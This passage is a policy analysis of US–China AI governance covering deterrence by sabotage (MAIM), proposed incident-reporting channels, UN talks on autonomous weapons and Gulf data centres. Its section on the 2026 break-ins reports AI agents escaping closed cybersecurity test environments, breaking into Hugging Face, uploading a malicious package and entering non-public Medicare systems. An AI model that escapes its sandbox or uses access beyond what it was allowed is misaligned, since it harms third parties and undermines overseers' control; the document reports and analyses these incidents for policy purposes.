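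Bessent thinks the US lead is already large enough to make talks worthwhile, but McGuire thinks it must at least double before an agreement is worth having.

A longer lead could also give American companies more time to be cautious. If they spent six months testing a new generation of models before going further, a lead of eight months would shrink to two, and a lead of 18 months would shrink to 12. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, Roytburg reported, so a company can choose to use its time this way.

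The American companies that share the lead over China also compete with one another. A company that pauses for safety may lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese company catches up. Sacks's warning that every month counts creates a similar problem, because if the government treats each month of the lead as too valuable to lose, nobody will spend any of it on safety, however long the lead is. Using the lead for safety therefore requires some way to make the leading companies pause together, which probably means a domestic rule of the kind Sacks opposes.

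One weakness of the bargaining plan is that it would increase China's fear of falling further behind, which McGuire says drives its AI policy. That fear might persuade Beijing to negotiate, or it might make Beijing hide more and race harder. McGuire's historical example does not settle the matter, because he credits the Soviet–American agreements of 1963 to the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened both sides, rather than to American superiority. It is also unclear why an American government two years ahead would accept limits on itself.

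### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It runs as follows:

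1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could soon develop weapons that overpower its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too.
2. The rivals cannot trust a promise of peaceful use, so they have strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They are able to do so. Frontier development needs enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, the companies' security is lax, and the supply chain for chips is fragile.
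4. They would start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed they could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.
5. A government that expects all this does not attempt to dominate the others.

The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss which projects they would attack, avoid hardening their own projects in ways that look like drastic escalation, and gradually introduce inspections.

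MAIM would stop the leader from turning a lead into dominance, but it would not protect the American lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not count it as racing, because it would slow both sides. Like the two versions above, it relies on power instead of a signed limit.

In nuclear deterrence, a country that suffers a first strike can still hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a condition. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1−π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of acting. If I is ignored, the prize must exceed D when π is 50 per cent, and nine times D when π is 10 per cent. The loser of a race to AGI would have no such second strike, and would share in the ruin if the winner lost control. MAIM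 therefore replaces retaliation with pre-emption, so its threat has to work before the race is won.

### Could a rival see it coming?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence and concludes that its greatest weakness is the red line. AI takes over research gradually, so no single moment marks the start of a recursion, and even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. A recursion might also finish before a rival could respond. MAIM's supporters say the threat of sabotage would persuade states to allow inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to make the threat.

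Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence does not need exact thresholds. They note that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. The comparison helps less than they suggest, because a vague threshold is tolerable when the event is obvious. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but foreign governments could miss a change in how a company does its research.

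Wildeford and Delaney point out that attackers using AI could hide their identity by imitating another country's methods, whereas a nuclear missile comes from a known place. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone learns who did it. This is true of the damage, but they also want early attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line, and that requires the rival to know who attacked. Otherwise, it might blame the wrong country.

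### Would sabotage work, and would it stay limited?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued. A state might therefore have to threaten targets outside AI to deter a determined rival, and such threats are more likely to lead to war.

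Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raise a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its programme under threat loses the programme, and so does a state that carries on and is attacked. If the two losses are about equal, the state may as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would still be useful, because the rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose safer methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. They also think few states would carry on in the face of sabotage. But if sabotage only raises costs and causes delays, MAIM becomes another way to gain time.

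Escalation is the gravest risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage American AI projects would not be believable. The United States could also resist such a threat by protecting its data centres and promising massive retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

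Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to attack one another's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Agreed steps of escalation would make the attacks less sudden. This is their best reply, but it shows only that MAIM may be better than an unregulated race, not that it is stable. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

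For MAIM to work, each government would have to recognise a bid for dominance in time, be able to defeat it, and believe that it could attack the other's data centres without starting a war. Each would also have to leave its own projects vulnerable to attack, which a government that wants above all to protect its lead is unlikely to accept.

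## The case for small practical steps

A government that expects its rival to sabotage its AI, as supporters of MAIM think it should, could easily mistake an accident for an attack. Many American and Chinese policy scholars want to reduce that risk. They doubt that Washington and Beijing can agree on limits soon, but think the two could warn each other about accidents, compare how they test models, and hold regular military talks.

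Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describe how an accident might escalate. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone knows what happened. Leaders might have only minutes to decide. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, adds that an AI agent could get into a country's nuclear command networks.

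The United States and China can reduce the risk of accidental war without slowing their AI development. They also don't have to trust each other, as long as both want to avoid such a war.

### Where the proposals differ

Most of the proposals would keep the talks narrow and separate from export controls. They differ on which subject should come first and whether the talks should ever lead to rules.

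*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that military AI is the most promising subject for talks. It proposes that experts from both sides work out what the Lima promise on nuclear weapons means in practice, and then take up conventional weapons. They could discuss, for example, what should happen if two countries' autonomous drone ships collide. The paper reasons that both governments want to avoid unintended escalation, whereas disputes over COVID-19 and Chinese surveillance would complicate any talks on the misuse of AI.

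In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, proposes starting with tests for extreme risks. The two sides could compare how they organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They would not share the prompts that extract sensitive data, or specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. Such talks would have been one-sided in 2024, but Shanghai AI Lab has since developed its own tests. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to Anthropic's.

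MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the most modest proposal in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They want the two countries to exchange information without bargaining, with each taking precautions for its own reasons. They interpret the Lima statement in the same way, arguing that each government already thought people should control nuclear weapons and that the two negotiated only over when and how to say so. Neither country can cheat on such an arrangement because neither has promised anything, but for the same reason it can change a government's behaviour only through what that government learns.

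Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, goes further. According to Baptista and Chen, she proposes that only a human should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes similar red lines and a military hotline for AI incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

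Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, focus on loss of human control over AI systems. They argued their case in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, presented a method for detecting early warning signs of such a loss, which borrows from intelligence agencies.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals as the best place to start. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet. Washington imposed such measures before the Shenzhen summit, but the summit still took place.

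People who have negotiated with China tend to expect less from such steps. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work to rate the chance of productive government talks on twelve topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The survey is weak evidence, since it covered only thirteen people, mostly drawn from one former diplomat's contacts, but the officials' doubts come from experience of failed talks.

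### How an incident channel would work

Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up an incident channel, but they have not published a design. The nearest precedent is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers created under a 1987 US–Soviet agreement, which exchange short, fixed-format messages at any hour. Al-Sayed points out that a government knows what its own missiles are doing, but private companies build the leading AI models, so officials first have to learn from a company that something has gone wrong.

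Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, offer a fuller design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. For the American side, they suggest the State Department, which already runs the US nuclear centre, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests frontier models. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies to Jiang's military hotline because they think political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes both civilian and military subgroups.

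Either arrangement would face what Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who understand frontier models best have little power, and the officials who have power cannot evaluate the models. In the US, CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release. The White House pushed out its new head after four days in April 2026. China has no government body that specialises in frontier risks and has authority to act on them. Asia Society concludes that an endorsement by the two leaders, without capable agencies behind it, "produces a channel rather than a process". So far the Treasury and China's trade negotiators have run the talks, and neither is an obvious recipient for a technical alert.

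The next problem is deciding what to report. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out gradual problems and attacks that clearly come from a state. But in the first hours of a cyberattack, when a warning would be most useful, often nobody knows whether a state is behind it.

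An alert would contain technical facts but no intelligence material or accusations. Jiang suggests that it could describe an unusual AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But even a short message can reveal too much. If a model has found a way into the software that runs power grids, a warning that helps the other country protect its grid may also show it how to attack other countries' grids. The sender would have to warn of the danger without describing the flaw, which limits what the receiver can do about it.

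How quickly one government can alert the other to an AI incident depends partly on the line between them. The existing Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. The speed of an alert also depends on how soon companies tell their own governments. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that New York's RAISE Act gives companies about 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that Chinese rules require rapid reporting of serious ones. The New York law takes effect only in January 2027. If a company took three days to report an incident, the alert would be late even over a line that carried messages in seconds.

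Elmgren and Koh's proposal would not oblige the receiver to do anything. Godek and Elmgren add a joint review after each incident. The receiver would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also call it an accident. The message would be more convincing if it included details the receiver could check, such as which computers the agent was using and how to shut it out. A history of accurate reports about minor incidents would also help.

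### The break-ins of 2026

Several incidents show what such a channel would have to handle. According to CNAS, four leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) reported in summer 2026 that some of their agents had escaped the closed environments used for cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* reports that OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible.

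Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins by Claude models. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also disclosed that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records.

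Probably none of these incidents would have triggered an alert under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because none required a large-scale emergency response. GCSP suggests that a shared definition could also include behaviour outside a model's intended limits, which would cover all of these incidents and many trivial ones. A broad definition would make important alerts harder to notice, but it would also keep the channel in regular use. One solution would be for each country to send minor cases in a monthly report and save the alert for incidents that might affect the other.

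A better definition would not have helped in the first days of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not know that its own agents were involved, so Washington could not have reported it. If the target had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have seen thousands of rapid hostile actions and perhaps traced them to American computers, but it would have received no warning. The channel would therefore have to carry questions as well as alerts. A Chinese enquiry could have prompted American officials to ask each developer to check its tests, although the developers would have been free to refuse.

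Washington would also have had reasons to keep quiet. An alert would have revealed how capable an unreleased model was and how poorly its developer had contained it. It would also have supported a complaint from Beijing. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a post by Chinese state television arguing that the United States should investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict its models. The paper still recommends that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and let the Chinese ask questions. Because the incident was already public, the briefing would have done Washington little harm. Volunteering information about an incident that nobody else had discovered would be much harder.

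Beijing would face similar temptations. American officials have considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and an admission that one had caused serious harm would strengthen the case for doing so. Beijing might not even know about the harm, because people anywhere can run these models without telling the developer. Xiao emphasises that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. That required no contact between the two governments, so it is better evidence for sharing defensive tools than for an incident channel.

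All this suggests that governments would use the channel mainly when an accident had affected the other country, or was about to, and that country was likely to find out. A misunderstanding would also be most dangerous in these cases.

### Lines that nobody answered

The main objection to a new channel is that Beijing has not answered calls on the existing ones. In April 1998, the two countries announced a secure telephone link between their presidents, according to War on the Rocks, and the Defense Telephone Link followed in 2008. Elmgren and Koh and Kimmel describe what happened in four crises.

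| Year | Crisis | What happened to the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | NATO bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese jet collide near Hainan | Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | China left the defence link unused and cancelled several military dialogues |
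| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crosses the United States | The Chinese military did not connect the US defence secretary's call |

The 1999 case is the closest to an AI alert because the country that had done the harm was trying to call. It still got no answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Baptista and Chen, blames the structure of the Chinese system, in which nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response. That may take days. If she is right, better equipment would not help much.

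A written notice has one advantage over a telephone call, which is that it arrives even if nobody answers. Chinese officials could pass it to their leaders while those leaders decided what to do. This would help Washington explain an accident, but it would not help Washington get an explanation from Beijing.

Supporters also argue that officials are more likely to communicate in a crisis if they already do so in ordinary times. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) present a habit of talking as IST's response to the September summit. Elmgren and Koh propose keeping the channel "warm" with regular non-emergency exchanges. Godek and Elmgren use the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea, as their model. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject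 is narrow and both sides gain something practical.

Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent wars, views the existing arrangements more favourably. It says the hotlines, maritime rules and defence talks have together contributed to stability, and notes that the two countries have had no major incident since 2001. The absence of major incidents could have other explanations, including luck and the caution of two nuclear powers.

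The argument from habit has its own weakness, because habits of contact have broken down when relations worsened. Kimmel recalls that after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change as well as military talks. Housing the AI channel in civilian agencies may therefore protect it less than Elmgren and Koh hope. The channel would probably work best for problems that neither government wants to politicise, such as a criminal group stealing a model. It would be least reliable during a confrontation over Taiwan, when an AI accident would be most dangerous.

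### Talks as a substitute for limits

Some critics fear that even a working channel would do harm by letting both governments appear to act. Kimmel accepts that each may have reasons to talk and do nothing, since talks give a summit something to announce, make a government look responsible, and can delay binding rules. But Kimmel argues that the two countries would still benefit from cooperating on some dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons.

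The Center for American Progress wants an "AI red phone", but would tie it to a discussion of limits to guard against empty talks. It also wants the two countries to agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat" serious enough to make both slow development, and to set up a working group on how to do so. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center suggests, without much confidence, that a Chinese offer to cooperate might change that. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep any deal to slow development out of the talks, because they think it would turn a useful technical exchange into an arms-control negotiation.

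There is little sign so far that talks have displaced limits on AI development. For more than two years after the Geneva talks, the two governments held no AI dialogue and agreed to no limits. MIRI, which wants a halt to frontier training, also includes secure communication channels among its first steps.

The criticism applies more strongly within the United States. Al-Sayed argues that a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies, because officials learned of some of the 2026 break-ins only when the companies chose to report them. Elmgren and Koh agree that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped, but would start building the channel anyway because waiting for better systems could delay it too long. The two positions are compatible if the American government does not use the channel as a reason to keep reporting voluntary.

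## The case for rules made through the United Nations, and China's position

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not bind Russia, Israel or any other country that builds or buys military AI. Most governments, the Red Cross and many campaigners want rules that cover every country. They are mainly concerned with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. China also says the United Nations should lead on rules for military AI, although it has not joined several texts that other countries wrote.

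### Why bind everyone?

A promise between the US and China would do little about autonomous weapons, because other armies and armed groups can copy them. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, links the demand for a treaty to the growing use of these weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. However, activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, say drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. The two accounts probably differ over what counts as autonomous, because people still fly many military drones.

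A bilateral promise would also reflect the fears of the two countries that made it, which mainly want to avoid an accidental war with each other. Bessent's rule that a human must launch any "major" operation would help with that, but it might still let a machine choose the targets of a small strike in a third country, whose people would have had no say in the rule.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to every country. It bans some weapons and restricts how armies may use all the others. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add to this law because it depends on human judgement. Before an attack, a commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. A commander who releases a weapon that picks its own targets may not know what it will hit, or when, and so cannot properly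 weigh the harm against the gain. If the weapon kills the wrong people, it is hard to establish who is responsible.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and UN Secretary-General António Guterres stressed the problem of responsibility in a joint appeal in August 2026. In their first appeal, in 2023, they had asked governments to agree on a treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit machines with the "power and discretion to take lives without human involvement" and restrict other autonomous weapons, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*.

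### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, notes that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

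In September 2026 an expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, described it as a first step towards treaty talks. The group works by consensus, so the United States, Russia and China must all have let the text pass.

On 22 October, an Irish-led group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, called for a strict mandate to negotiate binding rules. It proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). When the CCW's review conference met in November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*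 (2026).

Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms and largely favours letting each country impose its own controls. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened during the week.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
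| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

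Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. But the conference president, Julien Thöni, also confirmed that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Løvold attributes the last changes to Russia, whose chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold also blames the United States for helping to weaken earlier drafts. Nobody can tell whether Washington would have accepted the word "negotiate", because Russia's refusal meant it never had to decide.

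Under the decision of 21 November, experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Thöni thinks the work should clarify which weapons the law already forbids and which ones states could regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Requiring the experts to draft an instrument is progress, but any country can still veto the result.

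The day before, Bessent had announced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. If Trump and Xi had really agreed on it, Geneva would have been a natural place to propose it to other countries. Instead, American diplomats argued for voluntary norms.

### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they do not oblige any state to give up a weapon. Resolutions on weapons go first to the Assembly's First Committee, where every member state has a seat.

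| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | Military AI in general | 166 | 5 | 5 |
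| First Committee, November 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 115 | 8 | 44 |

These votes have mostly produced more talks. The 2024 resolution opened discussions in New York to all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. In October 2026 another resolution on autonomous weapons won 163 votes in the First Committee.

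The United Nations record of the 2023 vote lists Russia and India among the opponents, and China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among those abstaining. The United States is in neither group, but by November 2025 it had joined Russia in opposing the resolutions on military AI and nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

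The vote on nuclear command came a year after the Lima statement, which does not commit either country to support the resolution. The resolution covers AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications. Still, the 44 abstentions suggest that agreeing on AI in warning and communications is much harder than agreeing on who gives the final order.

### Declarations outside the UN

The United States has preferred to write principles and invite other countries to adopt them. In February 2023 it launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls for armed forces to follow international law and adopt safeguards against accidents and unintended bias and escalation. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China has not.

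The declaration resembles the Pentagon's policy, as Qi Haotian of Peking University describes it in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, so with the declaration Washington was mostly asking other governments to adopt an approach it already used.

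A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in 2023 in The Hague, where both the United States and China endorsed a call to action. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The United States and China did not sign.

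### Beijing's case

China calls its approach to military AI "human-centred". Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official at the foreign ministry, explained in A Coruña that countries should stop seeking absolute military advantage, obey humanitarian law and keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control. He said they should regulate military AI by category and level of risk, and make the rules through the UN based on broad consensus. He also said that China would not join an AI arms race, but would continue "military intelligentization", its term for bringing AI into the armed forces.

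The other half of China's position concerns access to technology. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive blocs and measures that cut countries off from the AI supply chain. In practice, those measures are mainly American export controls.

Beijing argues that access to technology and limits on its use belong in one negotiation. In its view, a country that leads in a technology can accept rules that preserve the existing gap, but the countries behind it lose the chance to catch up. If the leader also restricts their access to chips, they have reason to suspect that its safety rules are also meant to keep them behind. Developing countries have a majority at the UN but little influence over rules that the United States writes with its allies.

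In September 2026, China discussed AI with the United States even though the talks left out chips. This suggests that China will discuss shared dangers without first settling the dispute over access, at least when it wants better relations with the United States.

Jin Liang, a writer for the state newspaper Beijing Daily, gives less lofty reasons for China's refusal in A Coruña. Jin writes that China found principles such as "responsible use" vague and saw nothing in the text to offset the advantages of countries that started early. Jin adds that China is catching up quickly in military AI and wants to stay free to develop and deploy it. Jin writes that Washington similarly fears that rules would slow deployment and erode its lead. Jin is unusually frank about China's motives but, writing for a Chinese state newspaper, is not a neutral source on Washington's.

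Jin adds that neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping its word, and that both thought the declaration too general to be worth much. This seems hard to reconcile with the claim that the declaration might constrain them. Perhaps both governments thought that it could not stop a weapons programme but that critics could quote it against one.

### Extending the nuclear promise

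Chinese scholars have more specific ideas. Sun Chenghao, of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, proposes two ways to build on the Lima statement. The first is to widen it. China and the United States would ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and then take it to the UN. They might also apply it to other strategic weapons with a strong deterrent effect, although Sun would leave experts to define these in unofficial talks. The red lines on cyberattacks that Jiang, at Fudan, proposes would also widen the statement.

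The second is to make the promise more precise. The two countries would break the operation of nuclear forces, and possible conflicts, into steps and look for the risks AI creates at each. Suppose a satellite detects a missile launch, software classifies it, officers advise the president and the president decides. The Lima statement covers only the last step. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, so the two sides would have to identify the uses they both consider too dangerous.

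Qi explains that the earlier steps matter because a leader might keep formal control over nuclear weapons but act on advice from a biased or hacked system. AI might also help the stronger country find the weaker one's nuclear forces, which could tempt the weaker country to fire before losing them. Qi suggests promises not to use nuclear weapons first as one way to reduce this danger. China already has such a policy and the United States has never adopted one, so the concession would come mainly from the United States.

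Sun warns against rushing into detailed military talks, because nuclear forces are so secret that neither side will reveal much soon, but CNAS would begin with military AI. Both may be right, because officials on both sides can fear escalation enough to start talks and still be unwilling to discuss how their own systems work.

### The problem of consensus

The main objection to the CCW is that a single country can block the majority, as Russia did in November. Løvold concludes that governments serious about regulating autonomous weapons must now work outside it. The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, or a group of countries could draft a treaty on their own, as governments did with landmines in 1997.

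Either method could produce a treaty with clear prohibitions, but Russia, the United States and quite possibly China would stay out. The treaty would do little to restrain the United States and China, but it could still stop its members from buying or using the weapons, and it would give campaigners a standard for judging countries that don't join.

Defenders of consensus argue that a rule on weapons needs the support of the countries that make the weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry called the November decision a "significant step forward", and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The definition agreed in September shows that the major powers can accept a common text, but it is weak evidence that they will accept a ban, because a definition doesn't prohibit anything.

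The American position is also unlikely to change before the drafting ends. Trump opposes international control of AI, and the experts' mandate runs out before he leaves office in January 2029. If the experts produce a text that both the United States and China accept, it will probably be non-binding.

### Would general principles change anything?

A broad declaration can win signatures because it lets each government decide what it means. Neither the Political Declaration nor the Lima statement provides for inspections or penalties. A government can endorse "human control" while its armed forces build a weapon that other countries consider uncontrolled.

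Qi replies that even a minimal principle would be useful if China and the United States supported it together. They could agree, for example, to use AI-enabled weapons only under certain conditions, and work out the conditions later. Qi admits that such a principle would lack complete benchmarks for applying it. The suggestion makes more sense for Washington and Beijing than for countries that already agree, since the two rivals would at least be committing to discuss the same conditions. But if they never settled the conditions, each could claim to be complying whatever it did.

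### How much would China give up?

Critics suspect that China supports rules that would not restrict its own programmes. It abstained in 2023 and declined to sign in A Coruña. Li promised human control over "relevant" weapons without specifying which ones. China has also defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that few real ones would qualify (discussed in the section on limits to military AI).

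Supporters of the UN process can answer that the United States is protecting its programmes too, and more openly than China. They can also point out that China has made public promises about human control. Other governments can quote these promises to argue for a stricter definition when the experts start drafting, but they cannot compel China to accept one.

China's general support for UN rules is weak evidence of what it would accept, because China gives up nothing by offering it while Russia and the United States are blocking a treaty. The drafting in 2027 and 2028 should be a better test. China would make a real concession if it accepted a definition that covered weapons its own forces were developing.

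## What the Gulf states have built and what they want

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) influence AI more through the data centres they are building and their investments in American AI companies than through their votes at the UN, although most of the data centres are still only planned.

### Why AI companies go there

AI data centres use so much electricity that the industry describes them by the power they can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, announced a plan for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW. That is about three kilowatts per chip, so a one-gigawatt site could hold about 320,000 chips.

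The Gulf states have gas, strong sunshine and empty land. The original plan for an AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi covered ten square miles, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Gulf states also have investment funds large enough to pay for a data centre years before customers do. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), for example, had about $913 billion in assets at the end of 2024.

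Projects can get permits quickly because the officials who grant them are often close to the owners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42, the Emirati AI company leading the Abu Dhabi campus. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A foreign company that partners with G42 is unlikely to wait long for a planning decision.

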